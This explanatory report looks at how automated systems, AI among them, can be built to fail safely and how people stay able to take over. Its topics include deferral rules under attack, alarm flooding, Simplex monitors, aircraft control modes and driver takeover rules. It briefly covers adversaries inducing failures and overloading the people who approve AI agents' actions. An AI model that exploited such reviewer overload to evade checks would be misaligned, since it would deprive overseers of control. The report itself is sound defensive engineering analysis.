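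Montreuil and colleagues also prove a guarantee. The quantity they would like to minimise is the rule's loss under the worst permitted change to each input, but no efficient method for doing this is known, so they train the rule on a smoother substitute. They show that success on the substitute carries over. If the AI model is within ε₀ of the best it could be, and training brings the rule within ε₁ of the best possible result on the substitute, the worst-case loss is at most

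ε₀ + kε₁

above the best achievable, where k is a constant that depends on the substitute.

This guarantee is weaker than a promise that the system will work under attack. It covers only changes up to a chosen size that affect the choice of expert but not the experts' own answers. It also assumes that the family of possible rules contains a good one. The best achievable performance may still be poor. For example, the defended rule got half of the altered pictures wrong, which is consistent with the guarantee.

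The tests used simulated experts for the pictures, each with a fixed chance of being right, and AI models as the other experts. No people took part. A human expert who received an odd case might notice that it belonged to somebody else and send it back, which would reduce the effect. People also get tired and fall behind, which the simulated experts never did. A defended rule can't help when too many cases arrive that really are difficult, because it would correctly send them to people and there would still be too few people to handle them.

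### Too many alarms

Alarms are a simple form of deferral, in which software detects something unusual and leaves a person to decide what it means. *Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning* (Cary and Cebul, 2020), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes how researchers caused intrusion-detection software for industrial plants to raise many false alarms while the plant ran normally. Cary and Cebul expected staff to respond by making the software less sensitive or by ignoring its alarms, an effect known as alert fatigue. An attacker could then exploit their inattention.

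That was a prediction, because the research tested software, not the people who read its alarms. Cary and Cebul cite the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant as evidence about people. Many alarms at once made it harder for the operators there to understand what was happening. The airline pilots who switched off false warnings in the simulator provide more direct evidence, though each dealt with only one faulty system at a time.

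Alarms can overwhelm a team even if nobody gets tired. Say that a group of analysts can properly investigate 50 alarms a day and normally receives 40. Now false alarms push the total to 400, one of which is real. If the analysts can't tell from the outside which one it is, the chance that they investigate it that day falls from certainty to

50 / 400 = 12.5 percent

Making the software less sensitive can be the right response. If the change removes half of the false alarms and only a fifth of the real ones, the chance of catching a real one rises to 0.8 × 50 / 200, or about 20 percent. If it removes real and false alarms in equal proportion, the analysts gain nothing. They therefore need to know which alarms they are losing, which is hard to find out during an attack.

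Fatigue makes these figures worse, but it is uncertain by how much. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) models reviewers who improve as they warm up and then become less accurate as work accumulates. Its deferral rule tracks how much work each person has already done. This is sensible, but the evaluation uses a simulation based on psychological principles, so it can't show how quickly real analysts would tire during a flood of false alarms. People who approve AI agents' actions can be overloaded in the same way and start approving requests they haven't really read.

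A rule that protects tired reviewers also has to send their cases somewhere else. If everyone on duty is tired, each case must either go to a reviewer who is likely to make mistakes, wait a long time, or get an AI answer that nobody has checked.

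## How can systems be designed to fail without depending on an unready person?

Designers can reduce how much a failing system depends on people, at least at first. Training remote assistants better wouldn't help much when a whole fleet needs them at once, as in San Francisco, or can't reach them, as apparently happened in Wuhan.

When automation can't continue normally, the system can stop in a safe state, carry on with fewer functions, switch to a simpler controller or hand over to a person. Many systems combine these options. Engineers call it graceful degradation when a system is designed to lose functions in steps rather than all at once.

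| What the system does | What this protects against | What an induced failure can still achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Stops in a safe state | A crash or damage while nobody is in control | A blocked road or a halted plant |
| Continues with fewer functions | A sudden and complete loss of service | Slower or less protected operation, perhaps for months |
| Switches to a simpler, independent controller | Errors or tampering in the complex controller | Worse performance, or an accident if both controllers share a weakness |
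| Hands over to a person | Situations the designers didn't foresee | Mistakes and delays, if the person lacks practice, information or time |

The safe state depends on the machine. A car can pull over, but an aeroplane has to keep moving. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021), a tutorial on automatic safety systems, mentions aircraft that circle clear of obstacles and spacecraft that move to a safe orbit.

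Some industrial equipment is dangerous to stop abruptly. MITRE ATT&CK describes an attack on a German steel mill, reported in 2014, in which the uncontrolled shutdown of a blast furnace caused massive damage. Even an orderly stop achieves the attacker's goal if that goal was an outage. A stop of a few hours is acceptable for a town with a full water tower but not for a patient on a ventilator.

### A simple controller that guards a complex one

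Engineers often want to use a controller that performs well but is too complicated to check fully. A design called Simplex makes this less risky. According to *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017), Simplex was then about twenty years old and had become more important because controllers had begun to use machine learning.

*Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes the three parts of Simplex. A high-performance controller normally runs the machine. A simpler controller can keep the machine safe, though perhaps slowly or inefficiently. A decision module monitors the machine and switches to the simpler controller if the high-performance one is about to do something unsafe. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares this arrangement to a driving instructor's car, which has two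 steering wheels and two sets of brakes.

Deciding when to switch is the hard part. Hobbs and colleagues use the example of a car heading for a wall. A car two feet from the wall at 100 miles per hour hasn't hit anything yet, but no controller can save it. The module therefore has to switch while the simple controller can still stop the car. With speed v and braking a, stopping takes a distance of

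v² / 2a

Suppose the car is travelling at 20 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared, so it needs 40 metres to stop. But the module checks only ten times a second, and the complex controller might accelerate between checks. If it accelerated at 3 metres per second squared for a tenth of a second, the car would cover another 2 metres and reach 20.3 metres per second. It would then need 41.2 metres to stop, so the module should switch when the wall is about 43.2 metres away.

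*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) describes a test of this kind, which calculates what would happen if the complex controller ran for one more interval and the safety controller then took over. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a similar rule that adds a margin based on how fast the machine's state can change.

This design lets engineers check only the simple backup controller and the decision module, without proving anything about the complex controller. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, showed that checks during operation can even replace the advance proof for the backup controller. In one of their case studies, neural network controllers flew groups of F-16 aircraft without collisions, although they occasionally gave unsafe commands.

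Simplex is one of a family of methods called run-time assurance. Some of these methods keep the same controller and change an unsafe command just enough to make it safe. In either case, the safety guarantee depends on a mathematical model of the machine. If the car's brakes are wet and the model assumes they are dry, 43.2 metres may be too short. Hobbs and colleagues also warn that run-time assurance doesn't remove the need for some confidence in the main controller.

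The design works well against some attacks. An attacker who takes over the complex controller can make it issue dangerous commands, but the decision module stops the machine from following them. *A Container-based DoS Attack-Resilient Control Framework for Real-Time UAV Systems* (2018) applies the idea to drones, which switch to the safety controller after a fault or an attack.

The attacker may still be able to keep the drone in its limited mode. According to Hobbs and colleagues, some systems return to the main controller as soon as the machine is safe again, while others wait for a specified condition. Waiting seems wiser during an attack, because an immediate return could give control back to the compromised controller. But after a brief disturbance, waiting can leave the operator without the better controller for much longer.

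### Stepped modes in airliners

Airbus airliners lose automation in steps. In normal law, the usual mode, the computers calculate how to move the control surfaces in response to the pilot's sidestick, and they prevent the aircraft from banking too steeply, raising its nose too far or stalling. In alternate law, as on Air France 447, the computers still help control the aircraft, but some of these protections are lost. In direct law, the control surfaces move in proportion to the stick. If every flight-control computer fails on an A320 or A330, the pilots can still use the rudder pedals and a trim wheel to keep the aircraft roughly level while they try to restore the computers.

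Each step needs fewer working sensors and computers than the one before, so a fault seldom disables everything at once. Reducing this dependence is sensible because a computer with a false airspeed can't determine whether the aircraft is about to stall and might make things worse by intervening.

However, each step also leaves more work to the pilots. Air France 447's flight controls degraded as designed and the crew could still have flown the aircraft, but they lost control. An attacker who induced a failure could likewise cause an accident in a flyable aircraft if the crew didn't understand which protections they had lost.

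### Ten seconds, then a stop

United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets rules for Level 3 cars that keep to their lane at up to 130 km/h. They may drive themselves on roads without pedestrians or cyclists where a barrier separates the two directions of traffic. The regulation calls a takeover request a transition demand, and this is what has to happen:

1. The car detects that it can't continue. If it knows the reason in advance, such as the end of the motorway, it must ask early enough to stop before getting there. For a surprise, such as roadworks or a fault, it must ask at once.
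2. The car keeps driving while it waits. Its built-in screens stop showing films or anything else unrelated to driving.
3. After 4 seconds at most, the warning becomes more insistent.
4. If the driver still hasn't taken over, the car starts a minimum risk manoeuvre, but normally no sooner than 10 seconds after the first request. It turns on its hazard lights and brakes, in most cases at no more than 4 metres per second squared.
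5. The car stops in the safest place it can reach, which might be the hard shoulder or its own lane. It won't move again without the driver, who must restart the engine before using the system again.

At 130 km/h, or 36.1 metres per second, a car that doesn't slow down during the 10 seconds travels 361 metres. Braking then takes

36.1² / (2 × 4) ≈ 163 metres

so the car needs about 524 metres and 19 seconds in all. For a motorway exit that is easy to arrange. A car that discovers an obstacle 100 metres ahead can't wait that long, and the regulation requires a separate emergency manoeuvre for an imminent collision.

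Ten seconds is longer than most drivers take to respond to a transition demand in experiments, and the car stops safely even if the driver never responds. The car must also check that the driver is available to take over by detecting at least two signs, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, within the last 30 seconds. It must issue a transition demand if the driver unbuckles the seat belt or leaves the seat for more than a second. These checks can detect a sleeping driver, but they don't show whether a driver who is awake understands the traffic.

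The regulation makes an exception for severe failures, allowing the car to start the minimum risk manoeuvre immediately. The car may then be unable to meet all the other requirements, but it must still aim to return control safely. A severe failure of the automated system itself is defined partly by its very low probability of occurring, which makes sense for accidents but not for induced failures. The regulation covers cybersecurity in a separate section, so protection against an induced severe failure comes mainly from keeping attackers out.

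### Rules for cars without a driver

Regulation 157 assumes somebody is in the driver's seat. On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle standards forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reports that the cars must perform at least as well as a competent human driver. The forum also amended about 90 existing regulations so they can apply to cars without pedals or a steering wheel.

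The rules aren't in force yet. UN News expected them to take effect within about a month, but a formal notice that the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July gives countries six months to object. Draft Regulation 185, one version of the rules, will take effect unless more than a fifth of the countries in a 1958 agreement object. The secretary of the group that drafted the rules expects it to take effect in January 2027, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. Countries in that agreement can then sell approved cars to each other without further checks.

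The United States, Canada and China aren't part of the 1958 agreement, but they belong to another under which the forum approved identical rules. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis of the draft by the law firm Sidley, explains that each country in this second group decides for itself whether to put the rules into its own law. Sidley thought the United States almost certainly wouldn't.

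The draft doesn't include numerical limits like the 10 seconds in Regulation 157. Manufacturers must instead present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the car poses no unreasonable risk. This flexibility suits very different vehicles, but safety then depends heavily on which failures the manufacturer and the regulator think of. If they assume that a car is no longer a danger once it stops, they may overlook what happens when a hundred cars stop together.

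Regulators are still working out where a car should stop. The *ADS guidance and interpretation document* from GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, describes proposed guidance that would accept a stop in the lane, on the shoulder, off the highway or in a parking space. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), SAE proposed in April that even systems without a human fallback must aim for a safe location that complies with traffic rules.

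China published its own compulsory standard on 30 July 2026, and it will apply to new types of car from July 2027 and to all types a year later. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary, if the driver of a Level 3 car fails to take over, the car must be able to change lanes and must aim to stop at the roadside without obstructing traffic. It may stop in its own lane if a severe failure makes pulling over unsafe. Reaching the roadside requires more working equipment than stopping in the lane, so a damaged car may lose the safer option first.

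### When the machine rescues the person

Hobbs and colleagues point out that a person can be the main controller in run-time assurance. The automation is then the fallback, and it doesn't need hours of practice to stay ready.

In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 fighter over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from more than 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. A warning sounded in the cockpit, and the instructor, watching from another aircraft, shouted "recover" three times. At about the third call, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System took control, levelled the wings and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Neither the warning nor the instructor could have helped, because both relied on the pilot to act.

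The US Air Force began fitting the system to its F-16s in 2014 and has credited it with saving more than ten pilots. These cases are convincing because a jet seconds from the ground with an unconscious pilot would otherwise crash. But the number of rescues doesn't show how often the system fails to act or acts when it shouldn't.

Emergency landing systems go further. Garmin's Autoland, which American regulators first approved in 2020, can choose an airport, inform air traffic control, land and stop on the runway. A passenger can start it with a button, or it can start by itself if the pilot seems unable to fly. Its first known use in a real emergency was in December 2025, when a King Air lost cabin pressure over Colorado. The two pilots were conscious but left the system on, and it landed the aircraft safely near Denver. One landing is encouraging but is little evidence of reliability, and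 the pilots could presumably have intervened.

Rescue systems also have to avoid unnecessary interventions, which Hobbs and colleagues call nuisances. Pilots will switch off a system that often intervenes unnecessarily, just as many switched off the false terrain warnings in the simulator. An off switch protects the crew from a faulty rescue system, but it also lets them disable a working one, which then can't help a pilot who loses consciousness.

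### Starting from the worst outcome

A power company can't protect every device equally well. Idaho National Laboratory developed a method called consequence-driven, cyber-informed engineering, which starts from the outcomes the company most needs to avoid. Engineers then work backwards to the systems and people that could cause them, and look for ways to prevent those outcomes even if an attacker gets in.

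Idaho National Laboratory's *Baltavia Substation Power Outage* (2020) uses an invented country that hopes to export electricity to teach the first phase. A six-hour outage at one important substation would badly damage the country's reputation. The power company has cut its field staff, so it can work by hand at only a few substations at a time, and crews take three hours or more on average to reach one.

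The engineers score each possible event from 0 to 5 on three criteria. In this example, the spread of the attack has a weight of 1, the length of the outage a weight of 3, and confidence that the restored system is sound a weight of 2. An event that scores 1 on everything gets

(1 × 1) + (3 × 1) + (2 × 1) = 6

If the same event kept the power off for at least six hours, the outage score would rise from 1 to 5 and the total to 18. Much of the score depends on how quickly people can restore power. By this measure, saving money on field staff could turn a minor event into a serious one without any change to the computers.

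The weights are judgements, and another company might give the most weight to safety, which this example leaves out. The scores are useful mainly because they make managers say what they fear most. They don't predict how likely an attack is.

Once engineers know which outcome to prevent, they can often prevent it with a physical limit. A spring-loaded relief valve opens when the pressure gets too high, whatever the computers are doing. A water plant can keep so little of a treatment chemical connected to its pump that even the whole amount wouldn't poison anyone. Someone then has to refill the container more often, but that is easier than securing the pump against attackers.

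Non-digital backups can keep a service running, but only if enough trained people can get to them. Hand-operated switches at the Ukrainian substations let crews restore power, and a mechanical gauge can show a tank's level when the screens are wrong. Physical limits need nobody at the moment of failure, but they usually prevent damage without keeping the service running.

### AI in industrial plants

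Adding AI to an industrial plant introduces another component that can fail. In December 2025, CISA and eight other security agencies, representing seven countries in all, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The guidance recommends failsafes that return a process to traditional automation or manual operation. It also advises operators to decide in advance how poor the AI's output must get before they stop using it.

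A plant that falls back on an ordinary automatic controller may lose some efficiency, but one that falls back on manual operation may depend on people whose skills have faded, as CISA warns. A plant that adds AI to an existing controller would therefore do well to keep the old controller working, especially if its staff are few or new.

The guidance is stricter about safety, concluding that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these plants, partly because they can invent plausible but false information. It also recommends limiting active control by AI without a person involved. But it acknowledges that problems can escalate before operators notice them, so a person who only watches isn't much of a safeguard. The guidance also recommends independent safety limits, which can act sooner.

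Operators should ask suppliers for a way to disable AI features, and their emergency plans should cover how to bypass or replace a failed AI system. Where possible, plants should send data out to the AI without giving it permanent access to the control network, so that attackers can't use that access to get in. This guidance is voluntary and gives no evidence on how well plants recover when they follow it, so it is best read as sound engineering advice that nobody has yet tested against attacks.

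### Backups that fail together

A backup helps only if it still works when the main system doesn't. Engineers use the term common-cause failure for a single event that disables both. Say that a main controller fails once in 10,000 hours and that its backup fails to work one time in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both fail once in 10 million hours. But if one in twenty of the main controller's failures also disables the backup, the figure becomes

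1/10,000 × 1/20 = 1/200,000

which is fifty times as often. Adding another identical backup would hardly help, because the shared cause would disable that one too. The numbers are invented, and under attack the shared fraction could be far higher than one in twenty.

Even a perfectly verified backup can fail in this way. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* notes that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller, and works only if the safety controller and decision module run correctly. In the drone design, both controllers also receive the same sensor data. If a sensor in the earlier example overstated the car's distance from the wall by 10 metres, the decision module would switch with 33.2 metres left. The simple controller would brake as it should, but the car would still hit the wall at about 30 km/h.

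The usual remedy for shared faults is diversity. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) explains that copies of the same computing system remain vulnerable to the same faults, while different algorithms or types of sensor share fewer. Airbus gave the A320 two kinds of flight-control computer, with different processors and separately written software. MITRE ATT&CK recommends that plants have a backup communication method using different technology, and EASA's advice to keep ground-based radio beacons follows the same principle.

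Even diverse systems may share a power supply, a building or a maintenance laptop. The intruders in Ukraine in 2015 interfered with backup power as well as the computers. To check whether its backup is independent, a company should trace everything the backup needs, including the people who can start it.

A person is in some ways the most diverse backup, because malicious software that infects a controller can't infect its operator. But an operator who relies on the same false reading as the computer can make the same mistake, as most of Casner and colleagues' pilots did when they followed the faulty altimeter. CISA suggests training staff to check AI output against other sensors or their own senses. They might hear that a pump has stopped, for example, even though the screen shows it running.

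### Do extra modes make things worse?

Every extra mode costs money, needs testing and can itself fail. CISA says AI "inevitably generates new failure states" when a plant adds it to existing networks. The worst recent example in aviation, which involved no attacker, was the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing added software that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. The software relied on one sensor at a time, and false readings made it push the nose down repeatedly on one flight in 2018 and another in 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

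Extra modes can also confuse people. In a study by Casner and colleagues, pilots missed their assigned speed far more often in a partly automated climb than with the automation off. And a weaker mode kept only for emergencies gives an adversary a target, as old versions of TLS did.

An example with invented numbers shows when the cost is worth paying. Say that a car's main controller would cause a crash once in 10,000 hours, and that a monitor with a backup prevents 99 percent of these crashes. The monitor also stops the car by mistake once in 1,000 hours. The mistaken stops cancel the benefit only if the share of them that end in a crash is at least

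(1/10,000 − 1/1,000,000) / (1/1,000) ≈ 0.1

or about one in ten. Stopping on a motorway is dangerous, but probably not as dangerous as that, so the monitor makes each car much safer. Yet a fleet of 3,000 cars would have about three mistaken stops an hour, and an adversary who could trigger the monitor might cause many more. The same monitor could prevent most crashes and still give a city a traffic problem.

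The objection is therefore a good reason to keep extra modes few and simple, test them regularly and remove any that no longer serve a purpose. It is a weaker reason to have none, because relying on a person to take over also costs money and can fail. An automatic fallback is easiest to justify when a driver or pilot would have only seconds to act. An operator with a full water tower has hours, so a hand switch may work as well as a second controller.

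## How can people be kept able to take over?

People who remain the fallback need the skill to do the work by hand, and they need to understand what the system is currently doing. They also need tools and information that are still available when the system fails, and enough colleagues to keep the work going.

Each of these needs requires a different measure. Regular manual work maintains skill, and good displays keep people informed. Offline copies of records and a separate way to communicate replace those that an attack disables, and only reserve staff can make up for a shortage of people. Organisations can easily invest in the wrong measure. For example, drills would have helped the surgical residents who struggled with paper charts, but not the radiographers who lacked dose records.

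### Flying by hand on ordinary flights

On most flights, airline pilots fly by hand only during take-off and landing. The FAA issued safety alerts about manual flying in 2013 and 2017, according to Informa Markets' *If pilots focus on flight path management instead of on automation…* The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022) gives fuller advice and encourages airlines to let pilots fly by hand in normal service. It recommends that pilots sometimes do so for the whole departure and arrival, and perhaps for an entire flight. The captain decides when this is sensible, considering factors such as weather, traffic and the crew's experience.

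The FAA also recommends practice with different parts of the automation switched off. This makes sense, since the pilots in Casner and colleagues' study were worst at holding their speed in a partly automated climb.

Airlines should avoid quotas, such as ten hours of manual flying a month, unless scientific evidence supports them. This advice reflects the state of the research, but it gives airlines no number to aim for. Pilots on busy routes may also find few suitable moments to fly manually, and long-haul pilots have limited opportunities because several of them share one take-off and one landing.

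None of this advice is binding, but separate American rules require airlines to train pilots in certain manual skills, including recovering from a stall and flying without reliable airspeed. The copilots of Air France 447 had never practised either by hand at high altitude.

### Three hours with the stars

Celestial navigation is a way of working out a ship's position by measuring the height of the sun or stars above the horizon with a sextant. The US Naval Academy removed celestial navigation from its curriculum in 2006 and brought it back in 2015, as Arneson (2015) reports in *Charting a New Course*. The Navy also made it a standing requirement for new officers. The academy taught it for three hours within a longer navigation course, with homework and tests, and some students also studied it on summer training cruises.

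The Los Angeles Times (2015) gave the threat of cyberattacks as the reason for the change, but Arneson, writing for the Navy, notes that cyber threats "aren't the most likely reason" for electronic navigation to fail. Electrical faults and satellite malfunctions can also disable it. A skill that helps in all these cases is easier to justify than one that helps only in an attack.

But a 2017 article published by the U.S. Naval Institute, a professional association, criticised the three hours of lessons as too brief. It added that most Coast Guard sextants got more attention during annual property inventories than from officers on watch, even though Coast Guard policy required the largest ships to stay proficient. The policy evidently didn't ensure that officers practised.

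Even an expert can't use a sextant under thick cloud. In good conditions, it typically gives a position to within a mile or two, which is accurate enough to cross an ocean but not to steer through a narrow channel.

### Preparing to work cut off

CISA's *Primary Mitigations to Reduce Cyber Threats to Operational Technology* (2025), a short list of basic precautions issued jointly with the FBI and two other federal bodies, advises operators to practise running equipment by hand and to test their backups and standby systems routinely. It doesn't specify how often to practise, how many staff should take part or how well they should perform.

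Australia has set a more demanding target. *CI Fortify* (2025), from the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber security and intelligence agency, asks companies to be able to cut their vital control systems off from every other network for three months while still delivering critical services. During that time, staff will have to do most of the work that computers normally pass between the plant and other networks. Companies should also be able to rebuild the isolated systems from offline backups, in case the attackers were already inside.

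In May 2026, CISA told American operators to plan for weeks to months in isolation, according to Cybersecurity Dive, and to assume that telephone companies, internet providers and suppliers will be unreliable in a conflict. Because attackers may already have some access to a plant's network, operators should also practise replacing equipment or switching to manual operation.

The follow-up, the Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2026), gives more detail on how to disconnect. A company first identifies the systems and networks that its critical service needs. It identifies its most critical customers and decides how much it must supply them, for example in megawatts. After mapping the connections to its vital systems, it plans how to disconnect them in stages. An imaginary electricity company in the guidance starts by blocking remote workers, later cuts the links between its office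 and control systems, and finally isolates its vital systems completely. Managers decide beforehand what will trigger each stage.

Companies should test isolating all their vital systems, because testing just one can miss a hidden dependency. For instance, a control room may need an office computer to check passwords or keep its clocks right. A drill lets the company find and fix this before an attack, when it might otherwise lose the control room as well. The guidance also recommends keeping a paper copy of the plan and setting up emergency communications in advance.

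Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) similarly advised organisations in general, in its 2025 annual review, to keep plans on paper or offline and work out how teams will communicate without work email, according to the BBC's *Cyber attack contingency plans should be put on paper, firms told*. In July 2026, the NCSC published guidance on what to do after an attack. It covers gaining control of communications in the first hours and days, then getting back to the minimum needed to operate, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance to Aid Incident Response and Recovery*.

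This advice is mostly based on expert opinion. The agencies don't report whether companies that follow it recover faster. CISA has begun assessing how well some operators could work in isolation, which might eventually provide evidence, but layoffs, retirements and forced relocations have hit the regional offices that are supposed to help. By May 2026, the agency had approval to hire 329 people for critical vacancies.

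### Enough people for three months

Three months of manual work takes far more people than a weekend of it. Keeping one person at a site around the clock takes 168 hours of work a week, so with a 40-hour week the site needs

168 / 40 = 4.2 people

before anyone goes on holiday or falls ill. A company with six such sites needs about 25. If it normally runs all six from one control room with five operators, it is 20 people short, even if every operator is excellent at manual work.

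During a short emergency, the company could manage with 12 people on 12-hour shifts, but each would work 84 hours a week. Braham's two public works employees would have faced the same hours if their plant had needed constant staffing.

The Australian Signals Directorate acknowledges that some companies may not have enough staff to isolate their systems completely at first. It also warns that companies will compete for the same suppliers and incident responders in a crisis. A company can train office staff for simple manual tasks, keep in touch with retired operators or agree to share staff with neighbouring companies. Shared staff may not know the local equipment, but paper instructions and occasional visits would help.

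### Does practice work?

People lose skills without practice. *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) combined the results of 53 articles. After more than a year without practice, the average person's performance had fallen by 1.4 standard deviations, to below that of about 92 percent of people just after training. Performance fell more on thinking tasks than on physical ones. An officer who had three hours of celestial navigation training as a student would therefore probably have little usable skill a few years later.

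The best evidence on how often to practise comes from hospitals. In *Optimal Training Frequency for Acquisition and Retention of High-Quality CPR Skills* (2019), Anderson, Sebaldt and colleagues randomly assigned hospital staff to practise resuscitation on a manikin at different intervals for a year. At the end, 58 percent of those who practised monthly performed excellently, compared with 26 percent of those who practised every three months, 21 percent of those who practised every six months and 15 percent of those who practised once a year.

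An annual drill may therefore achieve much less than managers expect. But resuscitation is a short physical routine, and nobody knows whether restarting a water plant needs to be practiced as often. Even with monthly resuscitation practice, 42 percent of people fell short of the standard, so it is risky to rely on a single trained person.

What people practise also matters. Casner and colleagues tested 18 airline pilots on three emergencies that the pilots regularly rehearsed (*The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events*, 2013). The pilots responded well and similarly when an emergency came as rehearsed, but their responses were less appropriate and varied widely when the same emergency came unexpectedly. They had practised the response many times but had seldom had to recognise the problem first.

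Surprises in training seem to help people take over. In *Training Pilots for Unexpected Events* (2018), Landman and colleagues trained two small groups of pilots to handle control problems in a simulator. The group trained with unpredictable and varied problems later handled a new, surprising problem better than the group trained with predictable ones. The FAA also recommends unexpected exercises, such as flying a visual approach by hand from 20 miles out without automatic throttle or guidance from air traffic control.

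There is good evidence that frequent and varied practice improves performance in simulators and on manikins. Training has also helped drivers in simulated attacks. There seems to be no comparable experiment with the staff of a water or power company. A utility could run one fairly cheaply by drilling some crews monthly and others yearly, then giving them all the same unannounced exercise.

### Keeping people in touch with the task

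A display that shows what the automation is doing and how close it is to its limits can help people keep track of a task. The pilots of the Boeing 747 with the failing engine might have noticed sooner if the cockpit had shown how much the autopilot was compensating.

In *Making Adaptive Cruise Control (ACC) Limits Visible*, Seppelt and Lee (2007) tested whether a continuous display of the gap and closing speed helps drivers take over. Their simulated car kept its distance from the vehicle ahead but couldn't brake hard enough in some situations. Drivers with the display braked faster and more consistently in those situations, and none of them crashed. This benefit depends on the display being accurate, and during an attack a convincing false display could be worse than none, so operators also need some readings that don't pass through the same computers as the display.

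Another remedy is adaptive automation, which shifts work between the machine and the person as conditions change and can return a task to the person from time to time. *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996) describes a flight simulation experiment on this approach. In three 30-minute sessions, people steered and managed fuel while automation monitored the engines, and they had to notice when it missed a fault.

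For the first 40 minutes, all participants were poor at noticing when the automation watching the engines failed. Some then had to watch the engines themselves for ten minutes in the middle of the second session. After the automation resumed, they noticed significantly more of its failures than participants who never got the task back. Returning the task worked about equally well whether everyone got it back on schedule or only those who had been monitoring poorly did.

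Ten minutes of work is little effort for this improvement. But the experiment measured whether people noticed failures, not whether they could then run a damaged system for days. Each return of the task is also a handover and carries some risk, so a plant should schedule it for a quiet time and let the operator refuse it when busy. The plant should not let outside signals decide the timing, since an adversary might be able to influence them.

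### Exercises on the power grid

After the Ukrainian blackout of 2015, the American utility industry set up the Cyber Mutual Assistance programme in 2016, through which companies can lend one another computer specialists in an emergency. The programme extended their long-standing practice of lending line crews after storms.

Congress responded more directly to the manual recovery in Ukraine. The Securing Energy Infrastructure Act, which became law in December 2019 as part of a defence bill, set up a pilot programme to study ways to protect the most critical equipment, including non-digital and physical controls. The programme is voluntary, so it doesn't require utilities to install hand-operated switches or train people to use them.

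Every two years since 2011, North American electricity companies have responded to simulated cyber and physical attacks in an exercise called GridEx. Participants mainly rehearse decisions and communication, which matter a great deal when dispatchers can't see the grid. But a discussion in a meeting room can't show whether a crew could operate a substation by hand at night.

In November 2018, DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a more physical test on Plum Island, off Long Island. *Wired* reported at the time that utility engineers and security researchers had to try to restart a dead grid while another team attacked it. Such a restart, called a black start, is difficult even after an accident, because most power stations need outside electricity to start. To give crews information they would otherwise lack, the exercise tested tools for detecting the attack, communicating without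 the usual networks and independently checking which equipment had power.

Exercises like these are worth holding just for the problems they can reveal, such as a missing phone number or an incompatible radio. But they are weak evidence of how quickly a utility would recover from a real attack, because participants know an attack is coming and are not compared with a similar group that did not prepare. Organisers could learn more by recording how long each step took, including steps that failed, and repeating the exercise with less warning.

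### When practice costs more than it saves

Manual work on a live system can go wrong. Suppose that practice halves the chance that people fail to recover from an induced failure, from one in five to one in ten. If an adversary causes f such failures a year, practice prevents 0.1 × f losses a year. Now suppose that each practice session on the live plant has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing the same kind of loss. The harm equals the benefit when the number of sessions a year, n, satisfies

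n / 1,000 = 0.1 × f

which gives n = 100 × f. With one induced failure a year, weekly practice is clearly worthwhile. With one every ten years, the limit is ten sessions a year, and monthly practice does slightly more harm than good.

These numbers are invented, and they leave out ordinary breakdowns, which practice also helps with. The calculation is mainly a reason to make practice safer. Crews can work on a simulator, on spare equipment or at a time of low demand, with someone ready to switch the automation back on. Hospitals can rehearse on paper with imaginary patients. But a company that practises only on a simulator may not discover that a valve in the real plant has rusted shut.

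Manual work can also give worse results than automation when the system is working normally. A doctor who regularly works without AI to stay in practice may miss something that the software would have marked. Where possible, the doctor can read the scan alone first and then check it with the software, which provides practice and keeps the software's check. This takes longer, and only a trial could show whether it maintains skill.

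Experienced staff also retire, and they are often the only people who can teach the manual method. Norsk Hydro could call on retired workers in 2019, but a company that automated 40 years ago may have none left. Written instructions help, but they tend to leave out what an expert does without thinking, such as listening to a pump. New staff therefore need to work by hand alongside someone experienced before that person leaves.

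People cannot take over some tasks, however much they practise. An engineer cannot cut the power in a fraction of a second, as a protective relay must, and training cannot keep a pilot conscious through every high-speed turn.

### When is a human fallback realistic?

Before relying on people to take over, an organisation can ask whether they could do the task in the time available, with the information they will still have, and at the scale required. If the answer to any of these is no, training alone won't enable them to take over.

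The time available has to cover noticing the failure and understanding it, as well as the manual work. Imagine a town with 100,000 gallons in its water tower that uses 10,000 gallons an hour, so it has ten hours. The pump stops in the evening and nobody notices for eight hours. Finding the cause takes five hours and starting the pump by hand takes two:

8 + 5 + 2 = 15 hours

The town runs out of water after 10 hours, five hours before the pump restarts. If drills cut the seven hours of work to four, the pump would still take 12 hours to restart, which is too long. An alarm that doesn't depend on the plant's computers could cut the time staff take to notice the failure from eight hours to one, and the pump would then restart after eight hours even without extra drills. A full tower holding twice as much water would also be enough. Drills would be the right investment if staff noticed failures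 quickly but took all day to start the pump.

The same questions have different answers for past cases. These answers are judgements, and more detail about a case could change them.

| Who takes over | Enough time? | Enough information? | Enough people? | What is needed besides training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian field crews in 2015 | Yes | Yes, at the substations | Yes, for their regions | Working manual switches |
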